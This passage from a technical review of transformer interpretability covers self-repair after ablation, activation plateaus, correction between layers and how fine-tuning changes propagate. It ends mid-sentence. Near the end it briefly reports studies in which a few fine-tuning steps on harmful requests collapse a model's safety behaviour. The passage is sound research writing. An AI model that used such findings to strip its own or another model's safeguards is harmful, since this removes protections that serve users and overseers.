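For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head has a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S' is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (-0.5) = -0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, which gives a self-repair of 0.19 even though the outputs of the remaining components are unchanged.

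Rushing and Nanda confirmed this with heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in this model, so no other component comes after those heads and only the normalisation can produce repair. For one such head, on the tokens where it contributed most, replacing its output with output from another text shortened the residual stream in 91 per cent of cases, and replacing it with zero did so in every case. This is probably because the output of a head with a large direct effect tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, which also promotes the correct token.

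The paper estimates that, across many layers and models, normalisation alone restores about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but it calls this figure directional rather than precise. The share restored on each token was capped between 0 and 100 per cent because some values were extreme. Many tokens were at the cap, so the figure could almost equally mean that normalisation restores more than the whole direct effect on 30 per cent of tokens and little on the rest.

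Later estimates are lower, with normalisation restoring 1 to 15 per cent of the loss in the table above. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team measured. If a rival token in the worked example has a logit of 8, rescaling adds only 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 to the gap between the two tokens. The gap falls by 0.47, and the self-repair shrinks from 0.19 to 0.03. Measuring logit differences therefore removes most of this false sign when the two tokens have similar logits, and freezing the scale at its original value removes all of it.

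### Erasure that stops

Another false sign of compensation appears when a later component was already cancelling the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a neuron in a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, so together they add 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 while the direct effect falls by 1.0. The formula gives 0.7 of self-repair, even though nothing has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and copy suppression is the same pattern in an attention head.

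A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. When one head in the second-to-last layer of Llama 7B was ablated, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP replaced at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. Which neurons respond depends on the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. Besides these few, roughly 40 per cent of the neurons in the layer changed slightly, some in each direction, and these changes largely cancelled out.

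To tell erasure from backup, the researcher has to look at the later component in the intact model. An erasing component already writes against the answer there, and writes less after the ablation. A backup component contributes little until the first component is ablated, and then starts to help. McGrath and colleagues give a minimal version of each. If x is the first component's output, an erasing component always writes -x, whereas a backup component writes nothing while x has its normal value and writes that value when x is missing. In both cases, ablating the first component leaves the final output unchanged.

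A neuron that subtracts 70% of any signal in some direction may do the same to a new signal that fine-tuning adds there, absorbing much of the change. A backup head that acts only when a particular signal is missing would not be expected to counteract a new one. It is more likely to matter when training weakens an old computation, as unlearning does.

### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Language models also tolerate much larger damage. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining, in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept between 72 and 95 per cent of their original top-1 accuracy. The middle layers mattered least, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Removing the first layer ruined the predictions in every model.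 An earlier test in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that only the first layer was crucial.

More recent models behave similarly. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that removing layer 17 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.09 to 12.42. Removing more layers by one common method raised it further, by 11 and then 46 per cent. How redundant a layer looks also depends on the test. In Qwen3-8B, exchanging two layers changed the output far less than replacing one with the other, while in Llama and Mistral models the two tests gave similar results.

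Robustness to deletion is a reason to look for compensation, but it doesn't establish that the remaining layers compensate. In the middle of the network, what a layer writes to the residual stream is often small relative to the stream itself, so deleting the layer may do little harm even if every later layer behaves as before. To detect compensation, the researcher would have to compare the harm from deletion with the layer's direct effect, and also account for whatever the layer supplied to later ones.

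### Why later components respond

Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favors spare capacity. Dropout cannot be the whole cause, because Chinchilla also compensates and DeepMind trained it without dropout. Dropout may still strengthen the effect. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2, although the models also differ in other ways. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that a bad training update sometimes breaks a component, so a model with backups learns more reliably.

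The iterative inference hypothesis is more general. It says that the stream holds a running guess at the next token, which each layer reads and improves. If one layer fails to make an improvement, that improvement is still needed when the stream reaches the next layer that can make it. Several findings fit this hypothesis. The backup name movers also move names on other kinds of text, so they do more than fill in for the original name movers. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the stream that the original name movers normally read, the backups began moving names immediately. Rushing and Nanda also found a head in GPT-2 Medium that writes less when its own output is added to its input, as though that output marked the job as done.

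Other components don't fit the iterative inference account. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that track the previous token or continue a repeated sequence. These heads supply information that later layers need in a particular form. The layer experiments suggest a similar limit, since neighbouring middle layers can be swapped but the first layer can't. Lad and colleagues propose that the first layers assemble words from tokens, the middle layers build up features, and the last layers convert these features into a prediction and sharpen it. If so, iterative inference describes some parts of the network better than others.

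Self-repair could instead be a side effect of the experiment. An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no text would produce, and training did not prepare the model for such states. The normalisation effect supports this explanation because it comes from dividing by the length of the residual stream vector, and depends on how much the ablation shortens that vector.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested what happens when the intervention stays within the normal range. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers moved their activation in steps from its value on one statement towards its value on the other, and measured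 how much each of 81 later directions, many of them single neurons, contributed to the verdict. The contribution followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core signal: +1 is its normal value, 0 is the midpoint between the two statements, and -1 is its value on the opposite statement. The slope γ is how strongly the later neuron responds to that signal, and "own" is what the neuron contributes at the midpoint. A neuron with own = 0.2 and γ = -0.5 contributes -0.3 in the intact model, opposing the verdict, and +0.2 at the midpoint. Its contribution follows the same line, own + γλ, at every setting, but an experimenter who tested only these two might conclude that the neuron had started compensating for the lost signal.

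Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted two further settings to within about 9 per cent of each direction's range. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten name-task heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses that the researchers checked. They conclude that self-repair occurs when ablation releases an opposition that already existed.

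The straight line is good evidence against a switch that turns on only after damage, but weaker evidence against backup, because a neuron with own = 0.5 and γ = -0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 at the midpoint, as a backup would. The line also doesn't refute iterative inference, since a layer that corrects whatever error remains would respond in proportion to that error. The study covers one task at one token position, and the researchers chose the 81 directions because their outputs favour or suppress words about truth, so the share with negative slopes may differ for other tasks, positions or directions.

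Together, these results make it unlikely that abnormal activations are the main cause of compensation, because the responses appear even when activations are well within the normal range. Compensation seems more likely to result from what later components normally do. It is unclear whether training also favoured compensation because it makes the model more robust.

### Choosing an ablation

Replacing an output with zero is the simplest form of ablation and usually the worst. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and zeroing the head removes that average along with the information that varies between prompts. Zeroing also tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream more than other ablations do. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, zeroing a helpful head could raise the correct logit through normalisation alone.

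Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a component's output, but what it removes depends on which texts are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which the model needs to solve the task. Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another text, so the replacement is at least something the component could produce in normal use. Single substitutions are noisy, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15. A badly chosen text may also push the model towards a different answer instead of removing the original one.

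Each method also removes a different amount of signal from different prompts. In the notation of Ahmad and colleagues, setting a neuron to the value v gives

λ = 2(m - v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint of its activations on the two paired statements and Δ is its activation on the opposite statement minus that on the current one. Suppose these activations are 6 on the current statement and 2 on the opposite one, so m = 4 and Δ = -4. Mean ablation with v = 4 gives λ = 0 and removes the distinction exactly. Zero ablation gives λ = -2, which pushes the neuron well past its value on the opposite statement. For another pair, with activations of 5 and 4, the same mean ablation gives λ = -1 and reverses the signal completely, while zero ablation gives -9. Some of the noise in self-repair may come from uneven doses like these. Where matched prompts exist, it is better to choose the dose and test several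 values.

Some further controls separate the possible causes:

- Run the ablation twice, once with the final normalisation scale frozen at its original value. The difference between the runs is the normalisation's share.
- Hold the suspected repairers at their original outputs and see whether the loss grows. As a control, do the same to heads that hardly reacted.
- Use path patching, which changes what a component sends to chosen recipients and leaves its other connections alone.

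Path patching can test whether a later head responds directly to the signal that an ablation removes. When Gupta and colleagues completely ablated the name-retrieving heads in Pythia models, the backup heads responded. When they removed those heads' signal only from the backup heads' input, the backup heads barely responded or contributed slightly less. The backup heads had evidently also been reacting to changes elsewhere in the network. The copy-suppression heads did respond when the signal was removed from their input, so they seem to read it directly.

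### From ablation to fine-tuning

Ablation removes one signal abruptly and leaves all the weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning usually makes small changes in many places, often adds new signals, and may retrain the very layers that would have compensated. Training also runs with the upper layers in place, so it can enlarge a change until it overcomes their compensation. The 70 per cent that the Chinchilla model restored after ablation is therefore not an estimate of how much of a fine-tuning change later layers will cancel.

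The responses are more likely to carry over than their sizes. Copy suppression, for instance, reacts to a confident prediction of a word already in the text, whatever produced that prediction. If an edit makes a model answer "Rome", later layers could counteract it more strongly when the prompt mentions Rome. Ahmad and colleagues found the same opposing responses in the base versions of their four models, so instruction tuning had neither created nor removed them.

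Quantisation is closer to fine-tuning than ablation is, because it changes weights and leaves the component running. It stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. With a better method that did less damage, 55 per cent of the lost contribution reached the output in the 410M model and 91 per cent in the 12B model. Compensation therefore occurs after a change in weights, and here too it was weaker in the largest model. However, rounding errors only degrade what a head was doing, whereas fine-tuning pushes it towards a chosen result.

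The same subtraction can test a fine-tuned change. The researcher takes the new write, meaning what the changed weights add to a layer's output, and computes its direct effect on the target logit. They then add that vector to the base model's stream at the same layer, let the later layers run and measure the total effect. If the direct effect on the logit for "Rome" is 1.0 but the logit rises by only 0.3, the base model's later layers have cancelled 0.7. A total above 1.0 would mean that they amplified the change. Dilution cannot explain the gap, because the direct effect already uses the length of the final stream. With the normalisation frozen, the gap comes from the later layers' own response.

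## Predicting which changes fade: size, direction and depth

Comparing direct and total effects shows what the later layers did to a change only for the prompts and the size of change that the researcher tested. To find more general patterns, researchers have added artificial perturbations to many models. How much of a perturbation survives depends on its size, its direction and the layer where it enters.

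### Activation plateaus

The standard experiment moves step by step from one activation to another. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word. One pair began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with "very" or "in". They saved the residual stream at the last token after the first layer for both prompts, giving vectors A and B. They then ran the first prompt again with that vector replaced by

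A + α(B - A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final vector moved. If the later layers responded in proportion, the distance would rise in a straight line. In Qwen2-0.5B it hardly rose at first, then jumped, then levelled off again. The flat stretches are activation plateaus, regions around a normal activation within which perturbations hardly change the output.

Pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", gave almost straight lines. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both activations lie in the same region. Each curve is scaled to its own endpoint, so a straight line can still represent a small change. On this reading, a small change inside a region still has a small effect after passing through the later layers, and that effect grows in proportion to the size of the change.

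Training produces plateaus. The curves were close to straight in untrained models and became sharper with more training and larger model size, up to 7 billion parameters. Results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

Later experiments on GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer OpenAI model, traced where plateaus come from. Each additional layer after the interpolation made the flat parts flatter and the jump steeper, and early layers did this somewhat more than late ones. The researchers then froze one type of component at a time, fixing its output at the average over all the interpolation steps. Freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus, but freezing the attention outputs did not. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm, the normalisation step that GPT-2 uses, but that version began as an ordinary GPT-2 Large, so normalisation may still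 have influenced what its MLPs learned.

An invented example shows how many slight distortions can produce a plateau. Suppose a perturbation has moved the stream a fraction s of the way from A to B, and each layer changes that fraction to 3s² - 2s³. Over three layers, a perturbation that starts at 30 per cent falls to 22, 12 and 4 per cent, while one that starts at 60 per cent rises to 65, 72 and 80 per cent. A fine-tuning change that started at 30 per cent would seem to have been absorbed, yet doubling it would produce most of the effect of a complete switch to B.

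*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) describes a similar effect of size in diffusion language models, which produce text by removing noise in repeated steps. At layer 6, the researchers changed the model's internal estimate of its progress, then tracked it through the later layers. Most of the change had faded by the final layers, but the most extreme values left a lasting difference.

The choice of measure can create an apparent plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations in GPT-2 Small towards random directions while keeping their length constant. The output hardly changed until the rotation reached 40 degrees, which moves a vector by 68 per cent of its own length. They measured the output with KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so the curve starts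 flat in any smooth model. Logit differences and the length of the perturbation don't have this built-in flat start. The paper's comparison with artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution, which had no such plateau, is better evidence that the plateau is real.

### Choosing a fair random direction

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that the direction of a change matters. Turning an activation towards another real activation changed the output at a smaller angle than turning it towards an artificial one. The artificial activations had the same mean and covariance as real ones, so they varied as much as real ones along every direction. This suggests that GPT-2 is especially sensitive to features, the directions that represent concepts.

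Two months later, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. The direction from the original activation to a target is

x_target - x_base

so following it also removes part of the original activation, and such directions change the output more than ones that leave it alone. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, x_1 - x_2. Averaged over about 2 million tokens, real and artificial directions now had almost the same effect. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post saying that the baseline might largely explain its result on directions. The note left the result on plateaus unchanged.

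Another common baseline, a uniformly random direction, makes almost any change look important by comparison. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and GPT-2 Small responded less to uniformly random directions than to differences between activations. Researchers had earlier used this baseline to study sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct an activation from a small number of learned directions. The reconstruction errors changed the output far more than uniformly random errors of the same length, which seemed to reveal a serious fault. Most of the excess disappeared against the improved baseline, although how closely the effects matched varied by layer.

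The control for a fine-tuning change d should therefore have the same length, contain the same amount of the original activation h, and otherwise vary as real activations do. To build one, the researcher takes the difference r between two activations from unrelated texts at the same layer. Write d' and r' for what remains of d and r after removing any part that lies along h. Then

control = (d · h / h · h) h + (||d'|| / ||r'||) r'

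where double bars mean length. The researcher adds the control at the same tokens of the same prompts and repeats the test with many random pairs. If d fades no faster than these controls, its fading shows only how the layers treat perturbations of that general kind.

### Feature-specific error correction

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) revisited the question with a similar control. They start from superposition, the theory that models represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature leaves weak traces along many others. According to one theory, a model that computes with features stored this way has to suppress those traces while preserving real signals. If later layers do this, they should suppress a perturbation along one feature less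 than an equally large one split between two.

They rotated the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B at layer 2 towards one direction, towards another and towards mixtures of the two. For each, they found the angle at which the stream at the second-to-last layer had moved by a set amount. Let x and y be the sizes of the perturbation along the two directions when that happens, and a and b the sizes at which each direction reaches the threshold alone. They fitted the results to

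(x/a)^p + (y/b)^p = 1

Suppose a and b are equal. If p is 2, only the total size matters, so an even mixture reaches the threshold at the same size as either direction alone. If p is higher, the mixture has to be larger to reach the threshold. If p is infinite, the two directions have independent thresholds, and an even mixture has to be 41 per cent larger. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for the measured values.

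| Directions | How the researchers obtained them | Mean p | Extra size an even mixture needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 6% |
| Autoencoder | Most active directions of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 4% |
| MELBO | A search for directions that change a later layer most | 2.21 | 3% |
| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 1% |
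| Principal components | Main axes along which activations vary | 2.03 | under 1% |
| Random | Drawn evenly from the whole space | 2.03 | under 1% |

The most informative comparison is between the contrastive and random-difference directions, because they differ only in whether the paired prompts share a concept. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 2.29 to 2.62 and 2.00 to 2.10, don't overlap. The evidence for MELBO is weaker because its interval starts at 2.01. As the researchers rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to about 2. The contrastive result also held in Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Aya Expanse and Yi models, and at other layers and thresholds, with means between 2.24 and 2.63.

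The true values of p may be higher, because a contrastive direction only approximates the feature the model uses. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions. It dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

A 6 per cent difference is small, but the difference would be larger for a change spread over many features. If the formula held for 100 equally sensitive directions, a p of 2.42 would mean that an even mixture had to be 49 per cent larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect, but the experiment tested only pairs. Sensitivity varies much more between single directions. Measured by KL divergence, the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least. Testing a particular direction is therefore a better way to find out whether a change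 along it will survive than inferring the answer from p.

Searching for a high p also doesn't seem to be a reliable way to discover features. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that a p above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

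### Correction between neighbouring layers

These experiments all disturb the model, but the opposition that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighbouring layers, which they call the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism, occurs in ordinary runs. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' writes is about -0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models. Only direct neighbours show this opposition; layers further apart mostly write at right angles or reinforce each other. The opposition also depends on the token. When the researchers compared one layer's write on one token with the next layer's write on a different token, the average cosine was about -0.004, so the layers don't simply write in fixed, opposite directions.

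The opposition develops during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5 per cent of training. By 21 per cent, or about half a trillion tokens, it had appeared in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread.

The upper layer's opposition grew almost linearly as the researchers scaled the lower layer's write from zero to twice its normal size. When they removed the lower write, the upper layer sometimes wrote in the missing write's direction, much as in self-repair after ablation. The opposition began to weaken once the lower write exceeded two or three times its normal size, so later layers may cancel a smaller share of a very large change than of a moderate one.

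The researchers computed the upper layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input, to find which parts of the lower layer's write it cancels and which it reinforces. They made the matrix symmetric and found its eigenvectors, which are directions along which the layer responds to a change by writing a multiple λ of it. With λ = -1 the layer cancels the change completely, with λ = 0 it leaves the change alone, and with λ = 0.5 it increases the change by 50 per cent. The researchers looked at the 50 directions along which each lower layer's write was largest. In pairs of layers that showed correction, λ clustered around -1, with a smaller group around 0.5. In other pairs it clustered around 0. The 50 directions accounted for a little over 15 per cent of the write's variance, so the rest could behave differently.

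Suppose a perturbation of length 1 has a component of 0.8 in a direction that the next layer fully corrects and 0.6 in one that it reinforces. After that layer, the components are 0 and 0.9. The perturbation's length is now 0.9, but its projection onto its original direction is only 0.54. The corrected part may also leave a change in other directions, because the symmetrized Jacobian omits whatever the layer writes at right angles to each eigenvector.

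Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several possible interpretations and the next layer, which can draw on more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add hundreds, thousands and millions. They didn't test this idea, but correction was more common where context matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 12 pairs of layers showed correction on a newline token, compared with fewer than 8 on "sustainability". Later layers may therefore counteract a change more if it acts on numbers or punctuation than if it acts on ordinary words.

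Dropout may explain why GPT-2 and Phi models lack correction between neighbouring layers, although that is only a conjecture. GPT-2 still has plateaus, so plateaus don't require this correction, and a result about one isn't necessarily evidence about the other.

### Absorption or dilution of an injected vector

Hahami and colleagues found that the projection onto a concept vector added to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shrank over later layers. This means those layers wrote in the opposite direction and absorbed that component, so dilution alone can't explain why it faded.

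It is less clear whether the perturbation as a whole shrank, because the published curves show the cosine and the projection but not the length of the difference. In the two-direction example above, a single layer nearly halves the projection but shortens the difference by only a tenth. Repeated over many layers, this could remove the component along the original vector and leave a large perturbation in other directions.

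An added vector can also affect the model's processing at other tokens. Hahami and colleagues altered one of five sentences at layer 2 and measured how attention from the final token changed. For all 32 heads in layer 3, it increased most towards the altered sentence. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, using a vector four times as long as a typical activation at the first layer. Attention carried a trace of this change to the last token of the prompt, which the researchers had not altered. A simple linear classifier reading the residual stream at that token, 24 layers up, identified the altered sentence 99.1 per cent of the time.

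A detectable trace may have no effect on the model's output. Early in OLMo's training, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. In an untrained network, the classifier still reached 37 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Part of the trace evidently survives because transformers add and mix vectors even without training.

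In these experiments, the model identified early changes more reliably than late ones, even though early changes pass through more layers that could absorb them. When Hahami and colleagues asked it which of ten sentences they had altered, it was right up to 88 per cent of the time for changes at layer 2 and no better than chance for changes beyond layer 8. They attribute this partly to later layers weakening the signal. That is unconvincing, because a late change passes through fewer of them. A likelier reason, which they also give, is that too few layers remain after a late change to carry the information to the final token and turn it into an answer.

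They also used the same range of vector lengths at every depth, so their late changes were probably smaller relative to the residual stream, which usually gets longer in later layers. Rubin and colleagues scaled each vector to the typical activation at its layer, and the model's accuracy still fell from 89.6 per cent for changes at layer 0 to 37.7 per cent at layer 6. The best depth for a change therefore depends on what it has to do. A vector that directly raises the logit for "Rome" at the final token can work from a late layer, but a change to the representation of "Eiffel Tower" earlier in the prompt has to be made early enough for attention to carry it to the final token.

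### Error correction or something simpler

Plateaus don't prove that a model corrects errors. One reader replied to Heimersheim and Mendel that a model would produce their results even without superposition, as long as it predicts text well and represents concepts as directions. A good model should give nearly the same prediction for slightly different activations that mean the same thing, and a different prediction when the meaning changes.

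Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider two further explanations. Training may have made models generally robust, or real activations may lie on a curved surface within the full space, with later layers moving stray activations back onto it. Neither explanation requires the model to store more features than it has dimensions. Contrastive directions could still be special under both, since moving between "He ran home" and "She ran home" takes the model from one natural state to another.

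The p values suggest that the model treats some directions differently from their mixtures, and that a perturbation's total size isn't all that matters. They don't show why. Patrawala and colleagues examined a simpler explanation for their own finding. Normalisation removes information about the stream's length before each layer reads it, so one layer might write too much and the next might remove the excess. But correction also appeared in OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, which normalise in different places, and it cancelled some directions while reinforcing others. Normalisation alone should produce a more uniform reduction.

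For fine-tuning, these explanations often both predict that a change resembling a natural difference between texts should survive better than an equally large one in an arbitrary direction. Their predictions differ more for a change that combines small amounts of many features. Error correction might remove each small part as noise, whereas a model that pulls activations back towards natural ones could preserve the combination if ordinary text produces it.

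### Testing a small change in the weights

Even a small weight update can produce a change that persists through later layers. During fine-tuning, the training algorithm works backwards through all the layers above a given layer to calculate how the output error depends on that layer's write. The training signal is therefore much stronger for directions that the layers above pass on or amplify than for those they cancel, which receive almost none. As a result, training tends to produce writes that persist on the training prompts. Experiments with random vectors probably overestimate how much these writes fade on those prompts, but may be a better guide to rounding errors, which training hasn't selected.

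This selection is weaker on other prompts, so a test should include some:

1. Run the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and save the difference d just above the lowest changed layer. If training changed several layers, test each layer's new write separately.
2. Add 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times d to the base model's stream at that point, and let its original upper layers run.
3. Record the perturbation's length and its projection on d at each layer, and the change in the logit difference at the end.
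4. Repeat with matched random controls.

If the five sizes change the logit difference by 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the effect is proportional to the size and there is no plateau in this range. If the changes are instead 0.01, 0.03, 0.2, 1.5 and 4, there is a plateau, and the fine-tuned change is just large enough to get past it. A different wording that halved d would then cut the effect from 0.2 to 0.03, a drop of 85 per cent instead of 50. Comparing d with the controls shows whether the upper layers preserve this direction unusually well or badly. If d keeps 60 per cent of its length and the controls keep 20 per cent, those layers preserve d better than a typical perturbation of the same size.

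When a LoRA adapter modifies a matrix that writes into the residual stream, later layers may cancel some of the adapter's directions and amplify others. The adapter has only a few directions, so a researcher can test each one separately.

The logit difference should also cover more than the next token. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, disrupted different parts of the residual stream and let the models continue writing. Guda first removed the direction of the predicted token, then ranked the remaining directions by how much they varied between prompts. Disrupting the most variable directions changed the text immediately, while disrupting the next group changed it only several tokens later. A test that stopped at the first token would have missed this delayed effect.

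## Recognising small changes that have large effects

A fine-tuned change can also outgrow its matched controls, because later layers enlarge it. The simplest sign is a gain above 1 from one layer to the next:

gain_l = ||d_(l+1)|| / ||d_l||

As in the earlier tests, the layers above the change must keep their original weights. The researcher should compare the change's total effect on the logits with its direct effect, because a perturbation with a larger norm does not necessarily change the answer more.

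### How a layer stretches a perturbation

For a small perturbation, a whole layer acts like a matrix, its Jacobian J:

d_(l+1) ≈ J d_l

J includes the addition back into the residual stream, so a layer that didn't respond to a perturbation at all would have a gain of exactly 1. Real layers stretch some directions and shrink others. For example, a hypothetical two-dimensional layer might map (x, y) to (0.9x + 2y, 0.9y). It shrinks (1, 0) to (0.9, 0), but it maps (0, 1) to (2, 0.9), which has a length of about 2.2. The second perturbation's projection on its original direction falls to 0.9, so a researcher who tracked only the projection would mistake amplification for absorption. The layer's matrix is non-normal because y contributes to the new x, but x doesn't contribute to the new y.

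*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. Llama's early layers were strongly non-normal and its last layers much less so. The product of the Jacobians estimates how the whole stack changes a small perturbation, and its effective rank summarises how many directions dominate the result. Llama's effective rank was about 7 out of 4,096, and removing the non-normal part of its Jacobians raised this to 45. OLMo's effective rank fell from 326 before training to 42 after it, so the concentration is learned.

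The paper concludes from a low effective rank that only about seven directions survive Llama's layers. The low rank is better evidence that a few directions grow far more than the rest, because effective rank weights each direction by the square of its gain. If one direction grew a hundredfold and 100 others kept their full size, the effective rank would be 1.1, even though all 101 survived. The calculation also gave each layer a single token, so it leaves out any information that attention moves between tokens.

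### Following a perturbation from bottom to top

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tracked finite perturbations through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, by adding slight random noise to a token's embedding. The perturbation grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. Attention and MLPs tended to stretch it, while normalisation removed the part that pointed in the same direction as the residual stream. In the middle layers, the perturbation's size was almost exactly proportional to its starting size.

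The same pattern appeared in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini, but both models are small, and the noise was random and was added at the bottom of the network. A fine-tuned change at layer 10 would miss the early growth, and its direction would be set by training, so the curve is a poor guide to how much such a change will grow.

Activation plateaus are also compatible with slight noise growing proportionally, because a larger push can carry the stream over a plateau's edge. In the earlier invented example, each layer took an activation that was a fraction s of the way between two others and moved it to the fraction 3s² - 2s³. Near s = 0.5, a small extra push grows by a factor of about 1.5 per layer, or 3.4 over three layers. Near s = 0, the same push almost vanishes. If fine-tuning leaves the stream close to an edge, one more small edit can have a large effect, whether it is made separately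 or is the last of many accumulated edits.

Some amplification happens in the generated text rather than in the layers. When Jaca and colleagues generated text with the disturbed and undisturbed models, about 90 per cent of the pairs of texts were identical at first. Then one token differed, and because every later token depended on it, the two texts quickly diverged.

A large change in behaviour is not enough to show that later layers amplified a small change inside the model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train a single vector, which they added to the residual stream at one layer of an otherwise frozen model. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added after the last layer closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and full training, although no layer remained to amplify it. The vector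 mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave the unmodified model about three-quarters of the same gain.

### Why training finds sensitive directions

Random noise usually does little to a language model, so it is tempting to conclude that small fine-tuning changes will do little too. The main objection, as noted earlier, is that training favours writes that later layers pass on or amplify. A short calculation shows how large this advantage can be. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to what a layer writes at one token, meaning the direction in which a small extra write would raise the loss fastest. An extra write w changes the loss by about

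g · w

If a write w has length ε and points directly against the gradient g, the loss falls by ε||g||. If w points in a random direction in n dimensions, the loss typically changes by ε||g||/√n. With 4,096 dimensions, the write against the gradient has 64 times the effect of a typical random write of the same length. The same calculation over 8 billion weights gives a ratio of about 89,000.

Real training won't reach the full ratio, because it averages over examples whose gradients point in different directions and because the gradient changes as the weights move. The argument also covers only the behaviour that the training examples reward or penalise, so it gives no reason to expect a large effect on unrelated prompts.

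The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained fit this account. As the change made by a vector at one layer moved up through the model, it soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. At the top of the model, however, the changes from all the layers except the last pointed in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75. The later layers had evidently converted different changes into similar final effects. The researchers also trained replacement vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither worked as well.

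### Comparing noise with fine-tuning

One can test directly for small changes with large effects by moving the weights the same distance in random and trained directions and comparing the results. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced this way of mapping the effects of weight changes on safety, and Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended it to three types of direction in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*.

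Random noise had little effect up to a threshold. For Qwen2.5-7B, more than 90 per cent of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight, with 99 per cent confidence. A search for the most harmful direction of equal length found one along which every ability collapsed at the smallest step plotted.

Fine-tuning fell between these extremes, depending on the data. Along the direction of an official update to the model, safety held up about as well as under random noise. It failed sooner along the direction of training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Along the direction produced by ten training steps on harmful requests, safety collapsed quickly, while maths, coding and general knowledge held up as they had under noise. This is expected from the gradient argument, because those ten steps trained the model to comply with harmful requests and did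 not target maths.

Chen and colleagues also offer a counter-argument. They prove that resistance to noise limits the damage from any fine-tuning:

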